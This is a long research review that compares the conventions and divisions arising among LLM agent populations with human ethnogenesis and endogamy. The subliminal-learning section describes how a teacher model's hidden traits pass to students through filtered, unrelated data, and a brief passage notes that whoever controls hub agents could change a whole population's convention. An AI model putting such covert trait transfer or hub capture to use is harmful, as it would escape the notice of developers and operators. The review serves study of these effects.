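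Itkin then added a count of each opinion to GPT-4o's prompt, and its limit disappeared. This suggests that the older models had trouble extracting a narrow majority from a long list. However, GPT-4o identified the more common opinion equally well in long and short lists when that was all it had to do, and De Marzo and colleagues had also found that length had little effect on simple counting tasks. GPT-4o could apparently find the majority, but did so less reliably when asked which opinion it wanted to support. An operator can easily remedy this by showing agents a tally.

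The limit also depends on agents seeing everyone's opinion at once. In the naming game, where agents learn only from their own encounters, larger populations nearly always agreed, and the result was more predictable. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* attributes the contrast to this difference in what agents can see, so size alone does not seem to divide a population.

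### Disagreement without a split

ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* reports that large groups may split until they are small enough to agree. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) also describes large groups as splitting into factions. Both descriptions go beyond what the experiment measured.

The idea comes from the preprint's simulation of 150 Llama 3 70B agents, five times the critical number. After about ten turns per agent, the software checked whether everyone agreed. If not, it put the supporters of each opinion into a separate group and repeated the process in each. Groups kept dividing until they were small enough to agree twice in a row. De Marzo and colleagues intended this to resemble a community facing a series of important decisions, any of which might split it.

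But the researchers imposed the split. The agents failed to agree, but none of them left the group or stopped taking account of the other side. Supporters of k were not a faction, because the prompt didn't tell each agent its own current opinion. An agent that supported k therefore had no more reason to support k on its next turn than an agent that supported z.

An operator could supply the missing step by accident, for instance with software that assigns joint work to agents that gave the same answer. The resulting groups might then last. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* extends the formula to opinions that a model already favours:

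P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The new term, h, is the model's bias towards the first opinion. Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" consistently moved towards self-identification. When 90 percent of the agents started with biological sex classification, nearly all the groups stayed with it. Two separated halves of one population could therefore keep opposite opinions for a long time, even though all the agents have the same weights. A strong enough bias prevents this. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", Gemma groups ended up supporting renewable energy whatever their starting split.

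### Fewer partners

Agents in a large deployment will usually exchange messages with only some of the others. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated the naming game with two words and 1,000 to 100,000 agents. The simulations used the stored response probabilities of the four models in the study of group size. In the sparsest network, each agent had four fixed, randomly chosen partners.

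Llama had already failed to agree on two pairs of words in large populations where anyone could meet anyone. For the other 42 combinations of model and word pair, every run ended in agreement on every network. Agreement usually took longer when agents had only four partners, up to 12 times as long for QwQ agents choosing between "she" and "he". With 16 partners, QwQ populations never took more than 1.8 times as long as fully connected ones.

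For one of Llama's two difficult pairs, "young" and "old", having fewer partners even helped populations agree. Populations always agreed when each agent had four fixed partners, but never when the software reshuffled the partners before every encounter, so agreement depended on meeting the same partners repeatedly.

People may find it harder than simulated agents do to agree on a convention in a sparse network. Passaro and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which people developed a common convention when anyone could meet anyone, but not when each person had four random partners. The comparison is rough because the simulated agents had up to 100,000 rounds to agree, far more than volunteers would tolerate.

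The network also occasionally determined which word a population adopted. Fully connected populations of 10,000 GPT-4o agents always chose "she" over "he", but 95 percent of those with four partners per agent chose "he". Such reversals occurred in only two of the 42 combinations, but they mean that two isolated populations of the same model and size could adopt different conventions because their operators connected them differently.

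### Clusters

When agents interact with random partners, each has links to distant parts of the population. Workplaces are usually more clustered. For example, the agents that maintain a company's website might mostly message one another, and only occasionally message those that handle its accounts.

*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) studied clusters in a much smaller population of 16 agents, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents played the naming game with ten letters, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Each agent had three fixed partners and could see its last 2, 5 or 10 encounters, depending on the run. The researchers ran each combination of eight networks and three memory lengths 18 times, for a total of 432 runs. Each run lasted 1,600 encounters, or about 200 per agent.

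They call four of the networks decentralised. In these, an agent's partners were seldom partners of one another, and short chains of contacts connected the whole population. The other four, which they call centralised, had more clustering and longer chains between distant agents. Some agents in these networks connected separate clusters, although every agent had the same number of partners. Plainer names for the two kinds are "open" and "clustered", respectively.

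Clustered networks ended up with more competing conventions than open ones at every memory length. Inside a cluster, an agent's partners also play with one another, so they tend to settle on the same letter and keep reinforcing it. Another cluster can settle on a different letter before the few links between the clusters have much effect.

The scoring then helps hold the boundary in place. Suppose an agent has two partners in its own cluster who use M and one in a neighbouring cluster who uses Q. If it plays M, it matches two times out of three and gains an average of 50 points per encounter. If it switches to Q, it matches one time in three and averages zero. Its counterpart across the boundary faces the same payoffs, so neither has a reason to switch, even though both would score more if the whole population used one letter.

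This is the nearest thing so far to a group forming inside a connected population. Barth observed that ethnic boundaries can survive steady contact, and something similar happened here in a simple form, although each agent saw only letters and scores and so did not know there was a boundary.

### Memory

Longer memory left more conventions in use in both kinds of network, but it made the number of conventions settle sooner in one and later in the other. The table gives the average share of the last 50 encounters that ended in a match, and the point after which the number of conventions stayed close to its final level.

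| Network | Encounters remembered | Matches at the end | Encounters until settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Open | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Clustered | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Clustered | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

A long memory slows agreement on a common letter in an open network, because an agent hears different letters from different parts of the population and remembers ones that its partners have since given up. In a cluster, the partners mostly repeat the same letter, so evidence for it builds up in a long memory until the agent stops responding to the occasional outsider.

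The agent with two partners who use M and one who uses Q will waver less if it has a longer memory. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that they could predict agents' choices well with a rule of this kind: an agent uses whichever letter its recent partners chose most often. If the agent follows that rule, a rough calculation gives a 56 percent chance that M will lack a clear majority with a memory of two encounters, but only a 21 percent chance with a memory of ten.

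The 190 encounters in the last row are therefore the time the population took to become firmly divided. An operator who monitored only the match rate could easily miss this division. With the longer memory, clustered networks had more conventions than open ones but also a higher match rate, because most encounters were between agents that already agreed.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert recommend shorter memories and more mixing for systems that need a common standard. But in real work an agent may need to know what happened more than two messages ago, so adding links between clusters seems safer than shortening memory.

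The runs used one older Gemini model and required it to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then showed 240 of the recorded histories to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini in 95 percent of cases and GPT-4o mini in 94 percent, so the individual decisions do not seem specific to Gemini. It is less certain that whole populations of those models would divide in the same way, because small differences in individual choices can add up to a different collective result.

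### Agents between clusters

In all eight networks, agents that connected different parts of the network had lower match rates than the others. The gap was smallest with the shortest memory. The connecting agents received conflicting letters from their partners, and a longer memory kept more of those letters.

A person who lives between two villages can learn each village's word for a tool and use whichever one the listener knows. The agents could not keep a separate letter for each side in this way, because their records listed what each partner had chosen but not who the partner was.

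Giving partners stable names would probably help the agents in between the groups. It might also make the division last longer, because a bilingual go-between reduces the pressure on either side to change. Names would also let agents tell insiders from outsiders, which they would need to do before they could treat the two differently.

Well-connected agents face difficulties, but they also have more influence over a population's conventions. Passaro and colleagues tested networks in which a few agents, called hubs, had many more partners than the rest. Agents committed to a new convention could overturn the established one if they made up a median of 3 percent of the population and occupied the hubs. The median rose to 16 percent when the software placed them at random, and to 35 percent when they occupied the least connected positions. An operator could therefore use a few hubs to get separate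 clusters to adopt the same convention, but anyone who gained control of those hubs could change the convention for everyone.

### Randomness and shared records

Operators can also set the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, varied the temperature in populations of 50 to 150 agents running on three small models. One agent proposed a word, and the other answered yes or no. After a yes, both dropped all their other words.

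More randomness delayed agreement among Llama 3.1 8B agents and made little difference to Mistral 7B agents. Phi-3 14B agents did worst with the least randomness. They were still using about seven words after 90,000 encounters and had not agreed when the run ended at 175,000. Phi-3 agents often answered no to a word they already had, which prevented the pair from settling on it.

The prompt may explain much of that result. The agent saw a list of its words and had to answer whether to add the new one, and "no" is a sensible answer if the word is already on the list. De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that another wording could change the numbers. In De Marzo's task, varying the temperature between 0.2 and 1.0 made no substantial difference. Temperature can affect fragmentation, but an operator would have to test the particular model and prompt to learn whether raising it increases or reduces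 fragmentation.

Shared records are likely to matter more, because they connect agents that never exchange a message, including agents that run at different times. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world in which agents gather energy, communicate, reproduce and die. They can also write texts, called artifacts, that outlast their authors and that other agents can read and build on.

Lasting artifacts supported cooperation and informal norms in these populations. Agents developed earlier texts in different directions, so the artifacts formed branching family trees. Separate runs had different outcomes, which the researchers traced to particular inventions and ways of organising.

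TerraLingua's agents had limited lifespans, whereas the same 16 agents took part in each of Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's runs from start to finish. TerraLingua therefore comes closer to testing whether a group's habits can outlast its members. Its results call for caution, though, because an AI system's reading of the logs is looser evidence than a count of letters, and because its researchers gave the agents lasting personality traits, which built some of the variety in behaviour into the design.

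The branching suggests that a shared record can either keep clusters alike or help them grow apart. Newcomers to any cluster will find the same conventions if every cluster reads and edits the same file. But if each cluster keeps its own copy, the copies can diverge, and newcomers will learn their own cluster's version.

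## Learning only from one's own

An agent that joins a cluster and reads only that cluster's notes is like a child whose ancestors all came from one community. Both may meet outsiders every day but inherit nothing from them, which is how endogamy differs from isolation. In Wright's model, the migration rate m includes only newcomers who pass something on to the next generation, so two groups can share a street and a market and still drift apart as if they lived on separate islands.

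### Endogamy in India

India has about 5,000 distinct ethnic, linguistic and religious groups. Many of them have married within the group for a very long time, but their DNA shows that earlier generations did not. Moorjani, Thangaraj and colleagues (2013), in *Genetic Evidence for Recent Population Mixture in India*, studied 73 groups and found that most descend from two very different populations. One was related to Central Asians, Middle Easterners and Europeans, and the other had no close relatives outside the subcontinent. The two mixed between about 4,200 and 1,900 years ago, after which mixture became rare even between closely related groups.

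The dates come from the length of inherited stretches of DNA. A child of a mixed marriage has long, unbroken stretches from each population. Each later generation reshuffles them into shorter pieces, which average about 100/n centimorgans after n generations (a centimorgan is a unit of distance along a chromosome). In *A Shift towards Endogamy*, a poster about the same data, Moorjani, Thangaraj and colleagues date the mixture to about 108 generations ago for speakers of Dravidian languages and 72 for speakers of Indo-European ones. At 28 years per generation, that is roughly 3,000 and 2,000 years ago. If the two populations had kept intermarrying, new long stretches would have kept appearing and the dates would be more recent.

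It is less clear when each group closed. *Reconstructing the history of founder events using genome-wide patterns of allele sharing* (Tournebize, Chu and Moorjani, 2022) reports founder events, in which a whole group comes to descend from a small number of ancestors, in 66 of 118 South Asian groups. The events date from about 115 to 3,500 years ago, most of them within the last 1,000 years, well after the mixture. A founder event need not coincide with the start of endogamy, but the spread of dates suggests that groups closed at different times. Some are still much more closed than others. Among British Pakistanis in Bradford, the share of marriages within the biraderi, a kind of hereditary clan, exceeds 90 percent for Gujjars and Pathans but is about 60 percent for Sheikhs, according to *Fine-scale population structure and demographic history of British Pakistanis*.

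At least 14 South Asian groups with more than a million members each show stronger founder effects than Finns or Ashkenazi Jews do, although such effects are usually associated with small populations such as the Amish. *South Asian medical cohorts reveal strong founder effects* notes that there is little historical evidence that these populations ever crashed. Endogamy alone may produce the effects, because it limits how many people can become anyone's ancestors. In *50,000 years of Evolutionary History of India*, Kerdoncuff, Skov and colleagues (2024) sequenced the genomes of 2,762 people from across the country. About half of them had a relative as close as a third cousin among the other participants. The share was still 16 to 35 percent after the researchers adjusted for sample size and for recruitment from the same villages.

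The Vysya, a community of about three million in southern India, have roughly 100 times the usual rate of an enzyme deficiency that makes certain muscle relaxants dangerous during surgery. The deficiency is a good marker of their separation, but it doesn't explain their customs, because a marriage norm produced the genetic pattern. Genes are useful to historians because they show whom people's ancestors married and when.

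Customs, like genes, often pass from parents to children, so a child with two parents from one community grows up with one set of prayers and table manners. But children can also pick up words and habits, though not genes, from their neighbours. AI models have two similar channels, since they can take in text from any source and inherit weights, or changes to weights, through training.

### Advice to successors

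In the donor game, one player gives up some of its resources and another receives twice that amount. The group grows rich if everyone gives, but each player does better by keeping its own resources and taking what the others give. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used this game to see whether groups of agents could develop a norm of giving and hand it down.

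Twelve agents played 12 rounds, and no two met more than once. Before giving, an agent saw what its partner had given in the previous round, what the recipient of that gift had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. The six richest agents then survived, and six new ones replaced the rest. The new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then modified those strategies to write their own. Each run lasted ten generations and used a single model.

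| Model | Outcome of the five runs | Change in average donation per generation, best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cooperation grew in three and failed in two | +4.35% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Varied widely, with several rises followed by a crash | +1.23% |
| GPT-4o | Resources fell slightly in all five | −1.65% |

The split among the Claude runs is the most relevant result here because societies of the same model ended up different. In the three runs that succeeded, first-generation agents gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 percent of their resources. In the two that failed, they gave 44 and 47 percent. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society whose initial generosity falls below some threshold is bound to end in mutual stinginess. That is plausible, but with only five runs, the three successes would all rank above the two failures by chance one time in ten.

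The successful societies passed on a norm and not just a convention, since an agent could gain by breaking it and the others punished agents that did. One first-generation Claude agent planned to open with a gift of 40 percent. One in the tenth generation planned to open with 62 percent and, under a separate rule, cut its gifts to any agent that had given less than 24 percent. An agent from a failed society would presumably have fared badly among such partners, though Vallinder and Hughes did not test this by moving one.

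The researchers also gave donors another way to punish recipients, by spending resources to destroy twice as much of theirs. Claude societies became somewhat richer and Gemini societies much poorer. Gemini agents punished their partners in 14 percent of encounters, compared with 0.06 percent for Claude.

Selection is the obvious explanation for Claude's growing generosity, but the rewriting of advice could also produce it. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model always edits advice in the same direction, the norm will shift even when the survivors are a random half of the group. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes that the donor-game experiment cannot rule this out, so its own experiment includes a condition without selection. The difference matters for ethnogenesis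 because selection can magnify chance differences between two societies' first generations and drive them apart, while a model's tendency to edit advice in one direction pushes all of its societies the same way.

The experiment used models from 2024, and current ones may play quite differently. Each society was endogamous, in that it read only its own survivors' advice, but it also had no contact with other societies, so the results cannot show what endogamy does when societies still meet.

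### Notes that decay

Half of Vallinder and Hughes's agents survived each generation, so some old members were always present. Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, removed that continuity. Three agents could send messages and share a text store. Each cycle, the software started all three afresh, with no memory and little instruction beyond "Explore and play!" Text in the store and in the agents' inboxes also decayed. The software was likely to start scrambling an entry's letters and digits within about three cycles, and it deleted the entry after about 16. An idea could last longer only if agents kept reading it and writing it down again.

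Jones and Hauert ran this ten times for 100 cycles each. Five groups had two Kimi agents and one Gemini agent, and the other five had one each of Claude, Kimi and Gemini. The agents invented places, characters and projects, and some names lasted almost a whole run. To exclude words that agents had reinvented, the researchers counted only terms that spanned at least 20 cycles, appeared at least ten times, and never dropped out of use for more than ten cycles. They also set aside terms that occurred in several runs, which probably reflected the models' own tendencies. This left local vocabulary, such as "Aura-Polis" in one run and "Ghost-Orchard" in another.

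The groups also kept records differently. Four kept adding to a few large entries, four wrote new entries labelled with the cycle number, and two created hundreds of entries with descriptive titles but often left them unread. All three habits appeared with both combinations of models, so the choice of models alone did not determine which habit a group adopted.

This is much stronger evidence of persistence than the naming game provides, because every agent was new in every cycle and the vocabulary outlasted both the agents and the original notes. However, there were only ten runs, and without a comparison in which the text did not decay, it is unclear whether decay encouraged these habits or simply did not prevent them.

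Since every group mixed models from different companies, the names lasted by passing between model lineages. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes another mixed deployment, whose agents ran on models including Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They exchanged practical knowledge through messages and shared files, which one model can read even if another wrote them.

A norm that another model can read may still change as that model rewrites it. If Claude tends to edit advice towards generosity and GPT-4o towards caution, a norm of giving could pass from a Claude team to a GPT-4o team and gradually disappear over the next few rewrites. This is a guess, because Vallinder and Hughes kept their models separate.

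### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire traits of its teacher that do not appear in that output, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The experimenters tell the teacher that it loves cats, ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. The student, a copy of the same model that never sees the instruction about cats, then trains on the remaining lists. After training, it names cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

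The effect largely disappeared when Cloud's team used a teacher and a student with different base models. They gave a mathematical reason, which is easiest to follow in a simplified form. Let d be the small change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher, and let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about Jd. If a student starts from the same base and takes one small training step towards those outputs, its weights move by

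s = η JᵀJd

Here η is a positive number that sets the size of the step, and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying s by d shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

d · s = η |Jd|² ≥ 0

The result cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training text is about. If the student has a different base, the gap between its outputs and the teacher's is no longer Jd, and its table differs from J, so the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers only one small step, and we cannot predict from it how much of any particular trait will pass to the student.

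*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises work suggesting that most of the signal comes from the rare positions where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Excluding those positions from training mostly removed the effect.

### How closely related the models must be

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how the effect weakens as teacher and student become less closely related. They mainly used Pythia models with 160 million weights, which are tiny by current standards, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher. The table shows how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did, and the typical gain in those runs, in percentage points.

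| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order of text | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the last three rows contain more than three times as many successes as chance would likely produce, so a shared base is not strictly necessary for transfer. Without one, though, transfer was usually absent or slight. The strongest cases between unrelated Pythia models often needed so much training that the student's general language ability got worse.

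Experiments with larger models found a firmer barrier to transfer between different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of a liking for cats, dogs or tigers between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested the transfer of a skill, counting letters. A Qwen teacher that counted letters with 97.6 percent accuracy answered 11,000 unrelated requests, and student models were trained on the answers. A student with the same base got better at counting letters, though it stayed far below the teacher. A student based on a Nemotron model scored 9.8 percent before training and 9.5 percent after.

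Transfer can be fragile even between closely related models. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. They used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The student mentioned wolves in up to 50 percent of its answers when its instructions matched those in training, but in only about 13 percent without instructions, compared with 9 percent before training. The researchers found no effect in Llama 3.1. The effect also vanished when they trained all the weights, and they concluded that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA. That conclusion now looks too strong, because Tang and colleagues produced subliminal learning in Pythia while training all the weights.

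Developers can get past the barrier by training the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of on finished text. With this method, a liking for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students with the teacher's own base had no consistent advantage. But the probabilities can reveal the trait directly, because a teacher that loves bears may rate "bear" as a likelier next word even where nobody has mentioned animals. In a related test, Tang and colleagues hid the animal names from a student larger than its teacher, and almost nothing passed. In practice, this method is available mainly to developers who have the teacher's weights and whose models divide text into words in a similar way.

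Ordinary prose may also transmit more than lists of numbers do. Tang and colleagues mention two studies in which preferences passed from one model family to another through prose, even after filtering. The barrier therefore depends on the training material as well as on the student's relationship to the teacher.

### Averaging two models

Developers can also combine two models by averaging their weights, a form of model merging. If one descendant of a base model is good at French and another is good at law, their average will often have much of both skills. Averaging two models with separate origins usually produces nonsense, even if they have the same design and are equally capable.

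A network with two units shows why. Each unit multiplies the input by one number, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and then multiplies by a second number. The network's output is the sum of the two units' results. In network A, both numbers are 1 in the first unit and −1 in the second. If the input is 5, the first unit gives 5 and the second gives 0. If it is −5, the first gives 0 and the second gives −5. The output always equals the input.

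Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so it behaves identically. But averaging A and B position by position gives a network in which every number is zero, so it outputs zero for any input. This happens because the averaging pairs the unit that handles positive numbers in A with the one that handles negative numbers in B.

Ten units can appear in more than three million orders, and real networks have thousands of units in each layer. Two models trained from separate random starting points will almost never arrive at the same arrangement. Two models trained further from the same base start with its arrangement, and further training usually moves their weights only slightly, so each position still does a similar job in both. Averaging them can still fail if long training has moved their weights too far apart. Researchers have had some success averaging separately trained networks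 by first reordering one network's units to match the other's, but models of different sizes do not have matching positions to average.

The comparison with endogamy is weakest here. An Acadian and a Creole could have had healthy children, but social convention kept them from marrying. No such convention stops a developer who has the weights of a Claude model and a Kimi model from averaging them, but the result would not work. In this respect, lineages of models are more like species than ethnic groups.

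### Training on one's own output

When developers train each new model mainly on text that the previous one wrote, the quality and variety of the models' output can decline over successive generations. This is called model collapse, and people often compare it to inbreeding.

Models can lose facts by chance in the same way that villages lose surnames. Suppose one in every thousand of a model's texts mentions some obscure fact. A random sample of 1,000 texts has a 37 percent chance of leaving it out, and a successor trained only on that sample can't learn the fact or pass it on. Different lineages would lose different facts and so drift apart. But real training sets are vastly larger, so this kind of loss is slow. Models also tend to overuse common phrasings and neglect rare ones, which can reduce variety much faster, and this tendency may well be the same in every descendant of one base model.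 Collapse could therefore make each isolated lineage's writing less varied without making the lineages very different from one another.

Inbreeding harms people for another reason. A person has two copies of most genes, and a faulty copy often does nothing as long as the other works. The fault can pass unnoticed through many generations, until two relatives who both carry it have a child with two faulty copies. A model has only one set of weights, so it has no second copy to mask a defect.

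The remedies differ too. The child of a Vysya parent and an outsider is unlikely to have the enzyme deficiency, because the outsider almost certainly supplies a working copy of the gene. Developers can do much to prevent collapse without an outsider by including the original human text in every round of training, as if a village's founders could go on having children in every generation. They can also check a model's output before training on it, for instance by keeping only programs that pass their tests. A model that trains on its own best work can improve. A lineage of models that learns only from its own output and the original human text can therefore grow different from others without getting worse.

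### Two barriers of different strength

Groups of agents thus have two barriers between them, one easy to remove and one hard. The first exists only while somebody withholds one team's text from the other, so an operator can remove it in a minute by giving both teams access to the same folder, whichever models they run on. The barrier between weights remains, because averaging them still fails and subliminal traits still mostly don't pass from one lineage to another. Central Asian herders likewise had a stronger barrier in the male line than in the female line.

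An operator could find out which barrier maintained a particular difference by swapping the two teams' notes. A habit that moved with the notes would be held in text, like the names in Jones and Hauert's store, while one that stayed with the model would come from its weights, or from its instructions if those had not been swapped too.

Some habits would probably pass from one group to another and then fade. In the naming game, Claude groups could keep Q, whereas Llama 3.1 groups abandoned it. A Llama team that inherited a Claude team's notes might therefore start with Q, as the notes recommended, but soon switch to M.

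## What changes when members are copied

An ethnic group gains most new members through birth. Each child has a new mixture of its parents' genes and spends years learning the group's ways from relatives who do not all agree. An operator adds an agent to a team by starting another copy of a model, which takes seconds, and the copy has the same weights as the others. The operator can also duplicate an agent's memories, erase them, or replace the model a whole team runs on. Some of these differences make lasting division less likely, but several can make it more or less likely, depending on how the operator uses them.

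### No inherited variation

Wright's villages began with many surnames and lost them one by one, but a team of fresh copies with the same instructions is more like a village that has only one surname from the start. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples of how alike such copies can be. In one experiment, 30 agents started at the same time to build a game, and 18 of them gave their branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents who could talk to one another throughout to each make something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws scenes by following rays of light, or a compiler that can translate its own code.

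Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and will not all be Claude models. Different contexts should certainly increase variation, but *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that using different models may help less. The study gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 answers to each request from every model, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, average similarity was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote word-for-word the same motto for a self-help page.

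These scores probably exaggerate the effect. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2 because the answers have almost nothing in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison, with answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of those pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But neither team collected human answers, and people asked for a motto might also repeat one another.

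Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time. Of the 617 answers that offered just one metaphor, 85 percent compared time to a river. If two isolated groups each adopted one of these answers at random as a convention, they would differ at most 28 percent of the time. The rest contained many rarer metaphors, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. The models can therefore produce variety, but a group of them may need something in its context to prompt it.

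The lack of inherited variation makes it less likely that groups will drift apart by chance. However, it can make a division sharper once something else has caused one. For a habit that each member either has or lacks, and two groups of equal size, Wright's F is

F = (p₁ − p₂)² / [4p(1 − p)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that have the habit, and p is the average of the two. Suppose one team of copies is instructed to stress speed and another to stress care. If the members of each team respond almost identically, so that 95 percent of the first team and 5 percent of the second skip a certain test, F is 0.81. Human teams might respond less uniformly, with 60 percent of the first and 40 percent of the second skipping it, which gives an F of only 0.04. A small difference in instructions can therefore separate two teams of copies almost completely.

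Copies can also diverge with the same instructions. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) notes that some societies of Claude agents became generous in the donor game and others stingy, which the researchers attributed to sensitivity to initial conditions.

### One founder, or one founder twice

Acadia had a few hundred founders, but an operator can found a group from a single agent by giving its entire context to thousands of new instances. These instances start with everything that agent had learned, including its mistakes and odd habits. This is the most extreme form of the founder effect. With a single founder, the formula for drift without migration gives an F of 1 after one generation.

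Suppose a tenth of a company's agents habitually write dates with the month first. If the company founds two teams, each made up of copies of one agent chosen at random, there is an 18 percent chance that only one team will start with the habit. With 50 founders each, both teams would probably start with a few agents that had the habit, and could still settle on the same format. Copying a context therefore makes division more likely when each team descends from a different agent. It makes division less likely when a company copies its best agent's context to every team, which the company would have an obvious commercial reason to do.

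The operator can also fork an agent, which means copying it partway through its work and running both copies. If the copies join different teams, both teams will have a founder that remembers the same past, whereas a person who grew up in one village cannot found two others at the same time.

Forking makes it easy to start a second group, but the two groups have nothing to disagree about at first. They inherit the same conventions and will tend to keep the stable ones. Differences would come mainly from problems that arise after the fork. A fork is also easier to undo than a human division, because the operator can put both groups' notes in one folder. The combined notes may contain contradictory rules, however.

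### Resets and replacements

The Acadians kept their memories when the British deported them. But an operator can erase the culture of a team of AI agents in a moment by deleting its notes and ending all its running instances. The operator may not even know the team had a culture, since a reset is also a common way to fix a fault or free up storage.

Resets make a division less likely to last, provided they clear every place where the team keeps its habits. Jones and Hauert restarted their agents every cycle, but the invented names survived in the shared text store. A new division can still form after a complete reset, especially between small teams, because their conventions depend more on luck.

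Developers can replace the model behind every agent on the same day. In a human community, children arrive a few at a time and learn the customs by conforming to the majority. If every member is new, no majority knows the customs, so the new agents can learn them only from text. Replacing the model in all teams at once should also make the teams more alike, because it pushes them all towards the new model's tendencies. But if one team gets the new model months before another, the replacement may create a difference between them.

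### Training can make a habit permanent

A habit picked up in one setting can become a permanent feature of a model, as happened when OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the word "goblin" appeared 175 percent more often in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to an optional personality called Nerdy, which accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins. By those figures, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

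OpenAI had trained the personality with a reward for playful language, and the reward had usually favoured answers that mentioned creatures such as goblins. The habit then grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers that did not use the personality. OpenAI also found many goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training examples, and thinks that reusing the models' own answers as training data reinforced the habit. It withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress these mentions.

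Training made the habit last, but it also spread the habit beyond the group where it began. If a developer trains one shared model on several teams' work, one team's habit may spread to all of them and no longer set that team apart. Training makes division more durable only when each team gets its own model. Filtering out a telltale word may not be enough to keep those models alike, because subliminal learning can transmit a trait through unrelated text.

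### A habit through four models

Suppose the twenty agents that maintain an online shop once lost a day's orders because nobody knew how to undo a change to the code. Since then, the agents that check code have rejected any change that comes without instructions for undoing it. This norm exists only in the team's notes. The operator replaces the agents' model every three months.

If the operator keeps the notes, the new agents can read the rule and keep enforcing it. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends testing the new model on the old notes, because information can get lost when agents write, retrieve or read it. In the shop, the old agents may have recorded the rule without the reason for it, the search tool may fail to find it, or the new model may read it as a suggestion. Summaries add another risk. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), which studies how behaviour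 carries over when the model changes between sessions, instructs the model to summarise a web search by including every fact, constraint and answer, along with how it reached each answer. Such a summary could easily omit a way of working that nobody had thought to write down as a rule.

If the agents are replaced four times a year and the rule has a 90 percent chance of surviving each replacement, it has a 66 percent chance of surviving one year and about a 1.5 percent chance of surviving ten. Enforcement could improve these odds, because an agent that missed the rule would learn it when a checker rejected its work. But at least one checker in each new generation would have to learn the rule from the notes.

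Some systems store memories as numbers instead of text, which makes it harder to replace the model. *RPMem* (2026) tested a switch from one Qwen model to a larger one halfway through a series of user histories. The researchers kept the memory and adapted only the part that lets a model use it. The new model answered 85 percent of questions correctly, compared with 91 percent when the component that decides what to store had been trained for the new model from the start. When they switched from the larger model to the smaller one, the figures were 76 and 86 percent. Most of the memory was still usable, but the new model did worse with a component trained for the old one.

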